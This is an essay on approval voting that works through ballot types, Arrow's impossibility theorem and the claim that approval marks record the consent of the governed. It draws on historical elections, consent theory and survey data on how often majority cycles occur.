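# Approval Voting and the Consent of the Governed

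## Ballots, counting rules and Arrow's theorem

In approval voting, each voter marks any number of candidates without ranking them, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Several people came up with the idea independently in the late 1960s and the 1970s. They mostly proposed it to fix a well-known problem in ordinary elections, where two similar candidates can split a majority's votes and the candidate that majority likes least beats them both.

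Another argument for approval voting starts from consent. On this view, an election should look for the candidate whom most people are willing to be governed by. It should not try to derive "the will of the people" from voters' full rankings of the candidates, since many readers take a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 to mean that nobody can. Judging this argument takes both philosophy and arithmetic, and the philosophy is hard to follow without knowing what goes on a ballot, how officials count it, and what exactly Arrow proved.

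### What the voter writes and how officials count it

In *Voting Procedures*, Brams and Fishburn (2002) define a voting procedure by the ballots that voters may cast and the rule that turns those ballots into a winner. Steven Brams, a political scientist, and Peter Fishburn, a mathematician, are also the best-known advocates of approval voting, which is relevant when weighing their estimates.

Under choose-one voting, which political scientists call plurality voting, each voter marks one candidate. The candidate with the most votes wins, even with well under half of the total.

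Under instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates in order of preference. A candidate with more than half of the first places wins. If nobody has a majority, officials remove the candidate with the fewest first places and move each of that candidate's ballots to the highest-ranked remaining candidate on it. They repeat this until one candidate has a majority. The method, known in Australia as the alternative vote, descends from a scheme that Thomas Hare published in Britain in 1861 to secure representation for sizeable minorities.

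An approval ballot can look exactly like a choose-one ballot, except for the instruction to mark any number of names. Each mark counts as one full vote, even if the voter marks several candidates. Marking more names does not give a voter an unfair share of influence, since marking every candidate changes nobody's lead and has the same effect as not voting.

The three ballots carry different amounts of information. With five candidates, a choose-one voter has six options, counting abstention. An approval voter can mark or not mark each name, which gives 32 patterns, but only 31 differ in effect because marking all five is equivalent to marking none. A voter who must rank all five without ties has 120 options. An approval ballot therefore records more than a single choice does, but it cannot show which of two marked candidates the voter prefers.

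### One electorate, two winners

Suppose that 100 people vote on three candidates. Fifty-one rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 49 rank them in the reverse order. Each ranking is a preference ordering, a complete list of the candidates from best to worst, with ties allowed. The voter can compare any two candidates, and the comparisons are consistent, so anyone who likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, also likes A at least as well as C.

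| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose-one voting | 51 | 0 | 49 | A |
| Instant-runoff voting (first places) | 51 | 0 | 49 | A, at the first count |
| Approval voting, everyone marks their top two | 51 | 100 | 49 | B |
| Approval voting, everyone marks only their favourite | 51 | 0 | 49 | A |

A is a majority favourite, meaning that more than half the voters rank A first. A is also the Condorcet winner, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival, taken one at a time. Here 51 voters prefer A to both B and C. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who argued in 1785 that such a candidate, where there is one, ought to win.

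Yet if everyone marks two names, B wins with a mark from every voter, although nobody ranks B first. If all 49 of C's supporters mark B as well, B needs marks from only three of A's 51 supporters to win by 52 marks to 51. If everyone marks only a first choice, A wins. The voters' preference orderings are the same in all three cases, and only the number of names they mark differs.

### New York, 1970

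The November 1970 election for United States senator from New York shows how much the results of different counting rules can differ. James Buckley won with 39 per cent of the vote, against 37 per cent for the Democrat, Richard Ottinger, and 24 per cent for the sitting Republican, Charles Goodell. The Harvard Crimson's *Buckley Takes NY Senate Seat* (1970) described the result as a conservative tide, though Buckley had won less than half the vote.

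Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, used this race to introduce their case. Goodell and Ottinger were both more liberal than Buckley, and Brams and Fishburn judged that a majority almost surely preferred either of them to him. They argued that, with approval ballots, some of the 61 per cent who voted for one of the two liberals would have marked both to keep Buckley out. They also cited Stratmann's estimate that under approval voting Goodell would have received about 59 per cent, and Buckley and Ottinger about 55 per cent each. By that estimate Goodell, who had come last, would have won, because supporters of both other candidates would have marked him too.

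If voters' first choices had matched the votes they actually cast, instant-runoff voting would have eliminated Goodell first and transferred his ballots to their next choices. Ottinger would then have needed a little over 13 of Goodell's 24 percentage points to win. Brams and Fishburn thought Buckley would almost certainly have lost a runoff between the top two candidates. The same voters might therefore have elected any of the three, depending on the voting rule.

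The approval figures are a reconstruction, and the winning margin in them is only four points. They also fit poorly with the idea of a liberal majority united against Buckley, since he gains 16 points in them, almost as many as Ottinger's 18. If everyone still marked the candidate they actually voted for, Buckley and Ottinger together gained 34 points from other people's supporters. Goodell's voters, at 24 per cent, could not have supplied that with one extra mark each. Either some Buckley voters and Ottinger voters marked each other's candidate, or a fair number of Goodell's voters marked all three names, which would have had no effect on the result. Neither is what one would expect of people trying to stop Buckley. In the actual count, which is more reliable, 61 per cent voted for someone other than the winner, and the ballot gave them no way to record a second choice.

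### Who thought of it

Robert Weber, then a graduate student at Cornell, was on the losing side that year and again in 1971, when Ithaca elected a Democratic mayor with 29.1 per cent of the vote. The Republican nominee won 28.9 per cent, two independent Republicans together won 31.8 per cent, and an independent Democrat won 10.2 per cent. Weber (1995) recalls in *Approval Voting* that these two results led him to propose the new rule, and he seems to have been the first to call it approval voting.

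According to the publisher's page for Guy Ottewell's pamphlet *Approval Voting* (Universal Workshop), Ottewell wrote the earliest specific account of the method in 1968 but did not publish it until 1977. Brams came to the idea through "negative voting", which began to interest him in 1976. Under that scheme, a voter casts one vote either for a candidate or against one. *Going from Theory to Practice* (Brams and Fishburn 2003) describes how he met Weber at a workshop at Cornell that summer, where it became clear that negative voting and approval voting are equivalent with three candidates. A vote against C has the same effect as approving A and B. With four candidates the schemes differ, because no single vote for or against a candidate has the same effect as approving two of the four. Brams began working with Fishburn in 1977, and they published their joint article in 1978.

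Approval voting was in use long before theorists studied it. Brams and Fishburn trace it to Venetian and papal elections from the thirteenth century on, and to some elections in nineteenth-century England. Voters in the late Soviet Union did something equivalent when they crossed names off a list and left the rest.

### Majorities that go in a circle

In 1770 Jean-Charles de Borda, another French mathematician, objected to choose-one voting because the candidate with the most votes is reliably the one the electors want only when there are two candidates. He proposed that voters rank all the candidates and that each place earn points, from the most for first to the fewest for last. Condorcet preferred to compare the candidates two at a time, and he found a problem with this that theorists have studied ever since.

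Take three voters and three candidates, X, Y and Z.

- Voter 1 ranks them X, Y, Z.
- Voter 2 ranks them Y, Z, X.
- Voter 3 ranks them Z, X, Y.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, voters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Each candidate loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. A sensible person who preferred X to Y and Y to Z would also prefer X to Z, but here the majority prefers Z to X. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, known as a majority cycle or the paradox of voting. The same thing can happen in larger electorates. If 100 voters split 34, 33 and 33 among the same three rankings, X beats Y by 67 to 33, Y beats Z by 67 to 33, and Z beats X by 66 to 34.

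In a cycle, the order of the votes affects who wins. If the group votes first on X against Y and then on the winner against Z, X wins the first vote and Z wins the second. If X enters last instead, X wins. When everyone votes honestly, the last candidate to enter always wins. Brams and Fishburn's handbook chapter shows what happens when voters anticipate this. In the first order, voter 1 sees that if X beats Y, Z will win the election, and Z is voter 1's least preferred candidate. Voter 1 therefore votes for Y against X, and Y goes on to beat Z. When all voters look ahead in this way, the last candidate to enter always loses.

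### Arrow's theorem

Arrow opened *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* with this paradox and asked whether a method other than comparing candidates by majority vote would avoid it. Earlier writers had examined methods one at a time. Arrow instead listed a few properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have them all.

Arrow studied rules that take one preference ordering from each voter and return a single ordering of the candidates for the whole society. He called such a rule a social welfare function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern statement of the theorem, which places five conditions on the rule. Each condition is necessary to the result, since for each there is a rule that violates it and satisfies the other four.

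| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of voters' orderings. | Majority comparison, confined to an odd number of voters who all see the candidates as points on one line and like them less the further they stand from a favourite |
| Social ordering | The result is always an ordering of the candidates, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. | Majority comparison without that limit |
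| Weak Pareto | If every voter strictly prefers one candidate to another, so does the social ordering. | One fixed ranking, whatever the voters think |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no voter whose every strict preference reappears in the social ordering regardless of what the others prefer. | A copy of one voter's ordering |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The social ranking of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. | Borda's points |

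Arrow's theorem is that, with three or more candidates and at least two voters, no rule satisfies all five.

Arrow's 1950 list had two conditions in place of the Pareto condition. If a candidate rises in voters' orderings and nothing else changes, that candidate must not fall in the social ordering. The rule also must not fix the ranking of any pair regardless of what voters want. From these two conditions and independence, Arrow first derived the Pareto condition, and he then concluded that any rule meeting the remaining requirements is either "imposed or dictatorial".

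Independence is the condition that people most often misread, and Borda's points show what it excludes. The encyclopedia's example has three voters and four candidates, with four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a fourth. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two voters both rank them B, A, C, D. B has 11 points and A has 10, so B ranks above A. If voter 1 moves B from second place to last and leaves the others in order, B drops to 9 points, A keeps 10, and A ranks above B. The social ranking of A and B reverses because voter 1 now places C and D above B, although no voter has changed his or her preference between A and B.

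Arrow defended the independence condition with a story in which a candidate dies after the voters hand in their rankings. He argued that officials should strike out the dead candidate's name and choose among the survivors using the rankings that remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the story does not quite fit the condition. The death shortens the list of candidates and leaves the voters' preferences unchanged, whereas the condition compares two different sets of preferences over the same list.

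Nielsen, in *Limits to collective decision making*, gives a short proof of Arrow's theorem, taken from the economist John Geanakoplos. Suppose that a rule satisfies every condition except, perhaps, non-dictatorship. If every voter puts a candidate S at the very top or the very bottom, the social ordering must also put S at the top or the bottom. Otherwise, some candidate T would rank at least as high as S, and S at least as high as some other candidate U. Every voter could then move U above T without changing how either compares with S, because S is at one end of every list. By independence, T would still rank at least as high as S and S at least as high as U, so T would rank at least as high as U. But by the Pareto condition, U would have to rank above T, which is a contradiction.

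Start with S at the top of every list and have the voters move S to the bottom one at a time. The social ordering begins with S at the top and ends with S at the bottom, so there is one voter, D, whose move takes S from top to bottom. Take any two other candidates, T and U, and suppose that D prefers T to U. Rearrange the lists so that voters before D have S last, voters after D have S first, and D has S between T and U. By independence, moving S does not affect the social ranking of T against U.

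- As between S and U, every voter now stands where he or she stood just before D's move, when S was on top, so the social ordering has S above U.
- As between T and S, every voter stands where he or she stood just after it, when S was at the bottom, so the social ordering has T above S.

T is therefore above U, however the voters other than D rank the two. Repeating the argument with a different candidate in place of S shows that D also decides the pairs that include S, so D is a dictator.

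Arrow's theorem covers only rules that turn voters' preference orderings into a social ordering. Choose-one voting is such a rule if voters simply vote for their favourites, since officials could fill in every ballot from the orderings and rank the candidates by their totals. Instant-runoff voting also qualifies, with candidates ranked by the order in which they drop out. Approval voting does not, because a preference ordering doesn't show where the voter drew the line between candidates to mark and candidates to leave blank. If 51 voters prefer A to B to C and 49 prefer C to B to A, B could have anywhere from no marks to 100.

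## The will of the people and the consent of the governed

Some advocates think that approval voting's escape from Arrow's theorem matters for political philosophy as well as for mathematics. They begin with a bleak reading of the theorem, which Econlib quotes from the economist Alex Tabarrok, that when a group chooses, "there are no underlying preferences to uncover". If so, elections cannot show what the people want, and anyone who still wants elections needs another reason for them.

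These advocates reply that elections are for securing consent. Even if the people have no will for a government to carry out, voters can still settle for whatever most of them will accept. On this account, choose-one voting sorts voters into separate camps, one for each candidate, and puts the largest camp in charge. Instant-runoff voting does much the same in stages, merging camps as candidates drop out. Approval ballots let a voter belong to several camps at once, and the winner is the candidate whose camp comes closest to including everyone.

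If 51 voters rank A, B, C and 49 rank them in reverse, the first two rules let the 51 decide the winner, while approval voting can elect B, whom all 100 might accept. But if all voters approve only their favourite, the candidate with the largest group of supporters wins. In the cycle of 34, 33 and 33 voters, X would then win with 34 approvals out of 100, far short of a consensus.

### The argument in five premises

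In *It's Time to Ditch RCV, Embrace Approval Voting*, an advocate describes the approval ballot as asking voters "who do you consent to govern you?" and argues that a ranking cannot capture the answer. The claim about rankings is correct, since two voters may both rank A first, B second and C third even though one thinks only A is fit for office and the other objects only to C.

A voting rule that uses only rankings must treat two voters alike if they rank the candidates in the same order, even if one finds a candidate acceptable and the other doesn't. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, consider this difference critical information. They add it to the usual model of voting by giving each voter both a ranking and a line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates. They conclude that judgements of acceptability should take precedence over the standard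 tests of a good result, such as whether the Condorcet winner or the candidate with the most Borda points wins.

Approval voting can elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who would lose to every rival in a two-way contest. Most theorists regard this as a serious fault in a voting rule, but Brams and Sanver "see nothing wrong" with it if that candidate has the most approval, especially where people worry about a tyrannical majority. They also cite studies suggesting that approval voting will usually elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. They call their position a radical departure from the research that Borda and Condorcet began. They do not discard the older tests, but they hold that the judgements of "sovereign voters" about who is acceptable should be decisive.

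Together, the popular and the academic versions amount to an argument with five premises.

1. No voting rule can recover a coherent popular will from voters' rankings.
2. Legitimate rule rests on the consent of the governed.
3. A voter who marks a candidate on an approval ballot records consent to being governed by that candidate.
4. The ranking that an approval ballot omits is not needed.
5. The candidate with the most marks should win.

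Brams and Sanver need only the last three premises, with "finds acceptable" in place of "consents to". They write of acceptability and sovereignty, never of consent. For the popular version, however, premise 2 matters most. Someone who thinks the people do have a will could still believe that rulers need consent. But if legitimate rule does not rest on consent, it is hard to see why anyone should care whether a mark records it.

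### Consent in Locke and the Declaration of Independence

The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without giving consent. In his account, people form a political community by each agreeing to join it, and anyone who does not agree stays outside. The majority then decides for the community, including what form of government to set up, and every member has already agreed to accept the result. Locke defended majority rule on the grounds that a community that needed everyone's consent to each decision would collapse almost at once, because illness and business would keep many people away from any assembly and those who came would disagree.

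On this theory, the original agreement gives a member a duty to obey even when he loses a vote or opposes the person now in office. Locke sometimes used "consent" more loosely. He wrote that a government may not tax a man without his own consent, then explained that he meant the consent of the majority, given directly or through representatives they choose. People who treat the marks of 55 voters in 100 as "the consent of the governed" likewise substitute the majority's consent for each person's.

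The US Declaration of Independence (1776) states that governments derive "their just powers from the consent of the governed", and that the people may alter or abolish a form of government that destroys the rights it exists to protect. It defends a break with Britain, and its subject is a whole system of rule. Its complaints against the king include dissolving elected assemblies and imposing taxes without the colonists' consent, but it does not discuss how a community should choose among several candidates for one office.

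The idea has a better historical basis when applied to individual officeholders. In *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997), the French political theorist Bernard Manin asked why the founders of modern republics hardly considered choosing officials by lottery, as the Athenians had chosen most of theirs. He traced the change to the belief that authority needs consent. A people can agree to hold a lottery, but the draw does not show that anyone agreed to the person chosen. In an election, people consent to the method and, each time, to the persons chosen. Manin's account supports a link between elections and consent to a particular ruler, but it does not explain how people who voted against the winner have consented to him.

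If nobody may govern a person without that person's consent, no change in voting rules will be enough. In Cato Unbound's *An Incremental Win*, Thomas Knapp, an anarchist who favours approval voting, cites Abraham Lincoln's remark that nobody is good enough to govern someone else without their consent. Lincoln said it in 1854, in a speech against the spread of slavery. Knapp applies it to government in general and concludes that the best course is to take as many decisions as possible out of government's hands. He still considers approval voting and ranked ballots an incremental win, because a voter whose favourite loses may still get a second or third choice.

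### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

Philosophers usually distinguish express consent, which a person gives in words or by signing something, from tacit consent, which a person gives through other conduct or silence. An immigrant who swears allegiance on becoming a citizen consents expressly. Locke thought that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its highways tacitly consents to obey its laws while there. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. Immanuel Kant used a version of it, holding that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, since nobody has actually agreed to it, even if it may show that an arrangement is fair.

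If a mark on an approval ballot is consent, it is express consent, because the voter marks a name deliberately and could easily have left it blank. This is an advantage over older theories such as Locke's, in which a traveller on the highway consents but may have no idea that he is agreeing to anything.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked Locke's idea of tacit consent in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He argued that a poor peasant or artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving the country, so his staying does not prove consent. Hume compared him to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. Hume also criticized elections, which he thought a few great men usually settled among themselves unless a crowd followed some ringleader. Even in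 the Revolution of 1688, he wrote, a majority of seven hundred people decided the matter for nearly ten million.

Small voluntary groups are less open to this objection. *Society is a social construct, pace Arrow*, an online essay, holds that no definition of what a society wants is objectively correct, and looks for one that its members would have reason to accept. In an association that people join by choice, the group's "will" is whatever its adopted voting procedure produces. Majority voting works there as long as members' views on different issues are fairly independent, so that everyone can expect to be on the winning side most of the time. A faction that always loses will leave. Members consent by joining and staying, and the choice of counting rule is secondary. Most citizens of a state never chose to join it, and few can leave it as easily as they could leave a club, which may be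 why people look for citizens' consent in how they mark their ballots instead.

### Whether voting is consenting

The American philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that consent can create a duty to obey, but argues in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that most citizens have never given it. He treats consent as a deliberate act by which a person knowingly gives others a right they did not have before. Silence can sometimes be consent. If the chair of a board announces a new meeting time and asks for objections, members who say nothing have agreed to it. But they must know that their silence will count as agreement, have time to object, and be able to object reasonably easily and without too much harm to themselves.

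Simmons thinks that voting often fails this test because the voter may only be expressing a preference among options set by someone else. He gives the example of condemned prisoners who are allowed to vote on the method of execution. If they all choose the firing squad over lethal injection, they have shown which they prefer, but they have not consented to execution. With approval ballots, the prisoners could leave both boxes blank, which would at least record that they approve of neither method. But the firing squad would still win if one prisoner marked it and the rest left their ballots blank.

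Other philosophers have defended a link between voting and consent. John Plamenatz, in *Consent, Freedom and Political Obligation*, held that anyone who takes part in a free election to an established office consents to the authority of whoever wins it. Peter Singer argued more modestly in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973) that people who vote lead others to believe they will accept the result, and that this can oblige them to accept it even if they never meant to consent. He compared a voter who rejects the result to someone who lets others buy him drinks all evening, knowing they are taking turns, and then refuses to pay for a round.

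Neither defence supports premise 3, the claim that a mark records consent. Plamenatz's voter consents to whoever wins, and Singer's does too, or nearly so. If A and B are running and I mark only A, I have still accepted B's authority, should B win, as fully as A's. On their view consent comes from taking part, so it is the same whatever the voter writes on the ballot. Marks can record consent only if voters give it to some candidates and withhold it from others, and Plamenatz and Singer provide no support for consent in that sense.

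### Four attitudes and a ballot

Much of the trouble comes from using one word for attitudes that need not go together.

| Attitude | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting to a system of government | A new citizen swears allegiance to the constitution | An oath, or perhaps taking part in elections at all |
| Accepting an officeholder | Al Gore concedes the presidency to George W. Bush in December 2000 | Conceding, obeying, treating the result as settled |
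| Preferring a candidate | A voter would rather have Ottinger than Buckley | A ranking, or a vote where only those two are running |
| Not objecting | A resident who does not follow politics would shrug at any winner | Silence |

People can accept an officeholder they would never mark on an approval ballot. Gore said he strongly disagreed with the Supreme Court decision that ended the recount, but that he accepted the outcome. He plainly preferred himself to Bush, and most of his supporters would not have marked Bush. They could still accept Bush as president, just as people who voted against Buckley in 1970 could accept him as their senator.

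Ballot marks don't always reflect the other attitudes either. A revolutionary may vote for the mildest candidate while rejecting the whole system. A resident who doesn't care who wins may mark every candidate or stay at home, and both have the same effect on who wins.

Acceptability, as Brams and Sanver use the term, is another attitude, the judgement before anyone has won that a candidate is good enough to hold the office. It requires more than having no objection, since a voter may have no objection to a candidate she has never heard of. It is also independent of preference, since a voter may find two candidates acceptable and still much prefer one, or prefer one to the other and think neither fit. An approval ballot is better suited to recording acceptability than any of the other attitudes, but acceptability is very different from the consent that Locke wrote about.

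### Blank ballots, absent voters and lesser evils

Suppose that 100 people vote on A and B. Forty mark only A and 35 mark only B. The other 25 think neither candidate fit for the office and mark nobody, so A wins by 40 marks to 35. If those 25 were instead happy with either candidate and marked both, A would win by 65 to 60. A wins by five marks in both elections, but 60 people withhold consent from A in the first and only 35 do in the second. Anyone who takes marks as consent should think these elections very different, but under premise 5 they are the same.

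In Brams and Sanver's model, every voter marks at least one candidate. They assume that people never cast a ballot if some other ballot could do better and could not do worse. This rules out a blank ballot, because marking a favourite can only help that favourite. Marking someone is sensible for a voter who cares who wins, but in the model a voter who finds every candidate unacceptable also marks one, and officials cannot tell that mark from a willing one.

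A blank ballot can count for more if the law lets it affect the result. In Nevada, voters in statewide races can choose "None of These Candidates", but the named candidate with the most votes wins even if that option gets more. In the 2014 Democratic primary for governor, that option came first with about 30 per cent, and Robert Goodman won the nomination with about 25 per cent. In the Soviet elections of March 1989, a candidate needed more than half the votes, and voters could cross out a name even if it was the only one. Yuri Solovyov, the Communist Party's leader in the Leningrad region, ran unopposed and lost because most voters crossed him out. The Soviet rule came closer to requiring consent than simple approval voting does, because getting the most votes was not enough to win.

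Non-voters raise the question of who counts as the governed. If 60 of 100 eligible people vote and 33 of them mark the winner, the winner has the approval of 55 per cent of voters and 33 per cent of those eligible. Neither figure includes children and resident foreigners, who must also obey the law. Knapp points out in his Cato Unbound essay that some people abstain for reasons other than apathy, the explanation commentators usually give. The count is the same whether a non-voter is content, indifferent, ill or opposed to the whole process.

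In *Social Statics* (1851), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer mocked the view that citizens consent to the laws of the parliament they elect. On this view, he argued, a man consents whether he votes for the winner, votes against him or does not vote at all. Reading consent from approval marks avoids this absurdity, because a voter who leaves a candidate's name blank has clearly not consented to that candidate. The drawback is that voters who leave the winner's name blank are then governed without their consent.

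The voter who marks the lesser evil is the hardest case for premise 3, because this voter marks a candidate without seeming to consent. In the first round of the 2002 French presidential election, Jacques Chirac won 19.9 per cent of the vote. In the second round he won 82.2 per cent against Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far-right National Front. Many left-wing voters supported Chirac only to keep Le Pen out, and some carried placards urging people to vote for the crook and not the fascist. It would be odd to say that Chirac had gained the consent of a further 62 per cent of voters in two weeks. Voters in that election could choose only one candidate, but approval ballots do not remove the incentive to support a lesser evil. A voter who dislikes A and fears B has good reason to mark A, and the mark counts the same as an enthusiast's.

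### Riker's two views of voting

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker asked what voting could achieve if Arrow and his successors were right. He contrasted two views. On the populist view, which he associated with Rousseau, people are free when they live under laws that express their collective will, and voting is how they discover that will. On the liberal view, which he associated with James Madison, the only function of voting is to control officials by making it possible to remove them, so the result doesn't need to express what the people want as long as officials know they can lose.

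Riker thought that social choice theory had refuted populism. Different fair rules give different winners from the same voters, and people can manipulate the outcome by voting insincerely or by controlling the agenda, so nobody can tell whether a result reflects a popular will. Liberalism survives this critique because it requires much less of elections. The democracy that remains, he wrote, is "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". The political theorist Gerry Mackie rejects the antipopulist reading of social choice theory, partly because he finds no adequate justification for Arrow's independence condition. Riker's contrast between populism and liberalism is useful even to someone who agrees with Mackie, because it separates two possible purposes of an election.

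The argument from consent starts from premise 1, as Riker does, but requires more of elections than he thought they could deliver. It replaces the people's will with their consent, but still treats the result as expressing something that voters collectively give to the winner. A liberal in Riker's sense would not need elections to do this. If the purpose of voting is to keep officials afraid of defeat, choose-one voting may serve well enough, and the liberal view gives no reason to insist that the candidate with the most marks should win.

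Approval voting does have an advantage on Riker's terms, though it has little to do with consent. Suppose that more than half the voters want an official out, and that all of them could tolerate one particular challenger. If each marks that challenger and leaves the official blank, the challenger has marks from more than half the voters and the official from fewer than half, so the official loses, however many other names those voters mark. Under choose-one voting, the same majority would usually have to abandon its various favourites and vote for one candidate. Brams and Sanver likewise argue that approval voting makes it easier for voters to prevent a candidate's election. They mean that the candidate would lose on some set of sincere ballots, which is a weaker claim than that any particular majority can defeat the candidate.

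This argument works even if every mark means only "better than the one we have". It supports approval voting as a way to remove people from office, and it does not depend on premise 2.

### If consent means only acceptability

An advocate could concede all this and say that "consent" was only ever a stirring word for acceptability. Premise 3 then becomes much easier to believe, at least for voters who mark candidates honestly, but the meaning of Premise 2 changes. Premise 2 originally meant that nobody has a right to govern people who have not consented. If 55 of 100 voters approve the winner, the other 45 have not consented, and on that principle the winner has no right to govern them. Locke avoids this by saying that they consented to the system, but then their marks have no bearing on the winner's right to rule.

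In the new sense, premise 2 says that it is better for an office to go to someone whom more people find good enough. This is reasonable, since fewer people then live under an official they think unfit, and those who lose may take it better. *Losers' Consent* (2005), by Christopher Anderson, André Blais and colleagues, compared surveys from many democracies and found that people who had backed losing parties tended to trust government less and be less satisfied with democracy than those who had backed winners. A voter whose second choice wins may feel less like a loser. The surveys don't establish this, because they cover supporters of parties under ordinary voting rules, but an advocate of approval voting could test it.

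The weaker premise is a claim about which results are better, and it has little bearing on who has the right to rule. Buckley was New York's legitimate senator with 39 per cent of the vote, and he would have been no more legitimate with 55 per cent approval. The premise also competes with other reasonable claims about results, such as the claim that an office should go to the candidate whom a majority prefers. In the electorate of 51 and 49, if everyone marks two names, B wins with 100 marks. The 51 voters who put A first can agree that B is acceptable and still ask why that should outweigh what most of the voters wanted. Appealing to "the consent of the governed" seems to answer them, because consent in its original sense would override a mere preference, but the fact that more people find B good enough does not override a preference in the same way.

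An advocate can return to premise 1 and reply that the majority's preference carries no authority, because Arrow showed that preferences do not add up to a popular will. That reply would be more convincing if the preferences formed a cycle, but here they do not, and a majority prefers A to B and to C.

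## Does Arrow's theorem show that there is no will of the people?

Arrow's theorem allows for orderly results like the one in the electorate of 51 and 49. It implies only that a rule meeting his other conditions must fail to produce an ordering from some sets of rankings, and such a rule may succeed on others. Premise 1, that no voting rule can recover a coherent popular will from voters' rankings, could mean either that every rule will fail for some electorate or that no election ever reveals what the people want. The theorem supports the first claim, if one accepts Arrow's conditions, but the second needs a further argument.

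### Riker's argument

Riker made the best-known argument that Arrow's theorem shows there is no general will. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he led political scientists to discover Arrow's work. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding 2006) separates this argument from his point about strategic voting.

The argument from Arrow is a dilemma. A rule that meets the fairness conditions will sometimes produce a cycle, which is not a will. A rule that always produces an ordering breaks one of the conditions, so the ordering depends on the rule as well as the voters. Riker concluded that populism fails "because it is empty", pointing out that even Zeus, knowing every voter's true tastes, could not predict the group's choice without knowing its voting method.

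But Zeus needs to know the method only when different methods would elect different people. If every reasonable method elects the same candidate, he can name the winner from the voters' tastes alone. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often majorities form cycles and how often sensible methods disagree, both of which are measurable.

### Voters on a line

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black described a kind of electorate in which majority cycles cannot occur. Its members all see the candidates as points on the same line, for example from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they stand to either side of a favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If an odd number of these voters are lined up by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats every rival, which makes it a Condorcet winner. A rival to its right loses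 because the middle voter and everyone further left prefer the middle voter's favourite, and together they are a majority. Rivals to its left lose for the same reason.

In the cycle of X, Y and Z, each candidate comes last on one voter's list. But when the three candidates are placed on a line, nobody who thinks this way can rank the middle one last, so at least one of those voters must see the candidates differently.

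No large electorate satisfies Black's condition exactly, because some voters will put a moderate below both extremes. Barbaro and Kurella (2025) argue in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* that an approximate version is enough in practice, because cycles are unlikely as long as voters put the middle candidate last less often than the other two. In their survey data on the 2017 Dutch election, fewer than 20 per cent of respondents put the centrist party D66 last among three leading parties, and about 80 per cent had single-peaked preferences. D66 was the Condorcet winner, although it won only 12 per cent of the vote.

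### How often majorities form cycles

Theorists long expected cycles to be common, partly because of how they modelled voters. If each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings of three candidates, a large electorate has a cycle 8.77 per cent of the time. If every division of the electorate among the six rankings is equally likely, the figure is 6.25 per cent. Real voters do not choose rankings at random, but researchers had little evidence about them because ordinary ballots record only first choices. In 2014, Deemen's *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* still described opinion on the paradox as ranging from "very relevant" to "practically irrelevant".

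Several researchers have since used larger data sets. Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, took 1,022 surveys from 1977 to 2019 in which Germans scored politicians from −5 to 5, and checked every trio of politicians for a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella took surveys of 424,413 people after national elections in 59 countries and turned their ratings of parties or candidates into rankings. *BallotRank* (2026) uses ballots that voters ranked themselves, in public elections and in polls on a free website.

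| Source | Data | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Trios of German politicians | 181,579 | 206 cycles (0.11%) |
| Barbaro and Kurella | National elections, from surveys | 253 | One cycle (Peru, 2011) |
| *BallotRank* | US ranked-choice elections | 538 | Two with no Condorcet winner |
| *BallotRank* | Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 with no Condorcet winner |
| *BallotRank* | Online polls | 22,309 | 26% with no Condorcet winner |

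Even the Peruvian case is doubtful. Barbaro and Kurella redrew their sample at random 10,000 times, and about three-quarters of the new samples had no cycle. When they gave more weight to groups the survey under-represented, the cycle disappeared, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 per cent of the samples.

Close contests need not produce cycles either. In the Dutch survey, D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 342 to 327, and the VVD beat GreenLeft by only 376 to 368. Reversing both results could have created a cycle, but the only ranking that would help to reverse both is GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only 50 of the 938 respondents held this ranking, which puts the left first and the centre last.

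The online polls fit this explanation, since people use them for many questions that have no left and right. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a similar mixture of rankings, including sports results. Overall, 86 per cent of its cases have a candidate who beats every rival, and a further 8 per cent have one who ties with at least one rival but loses to none. The remaining 6 per cent must contain a cycle, since every candidate loses to another. By the same reasoning, 35 per cent of the cases that rank cities contain a cycle.

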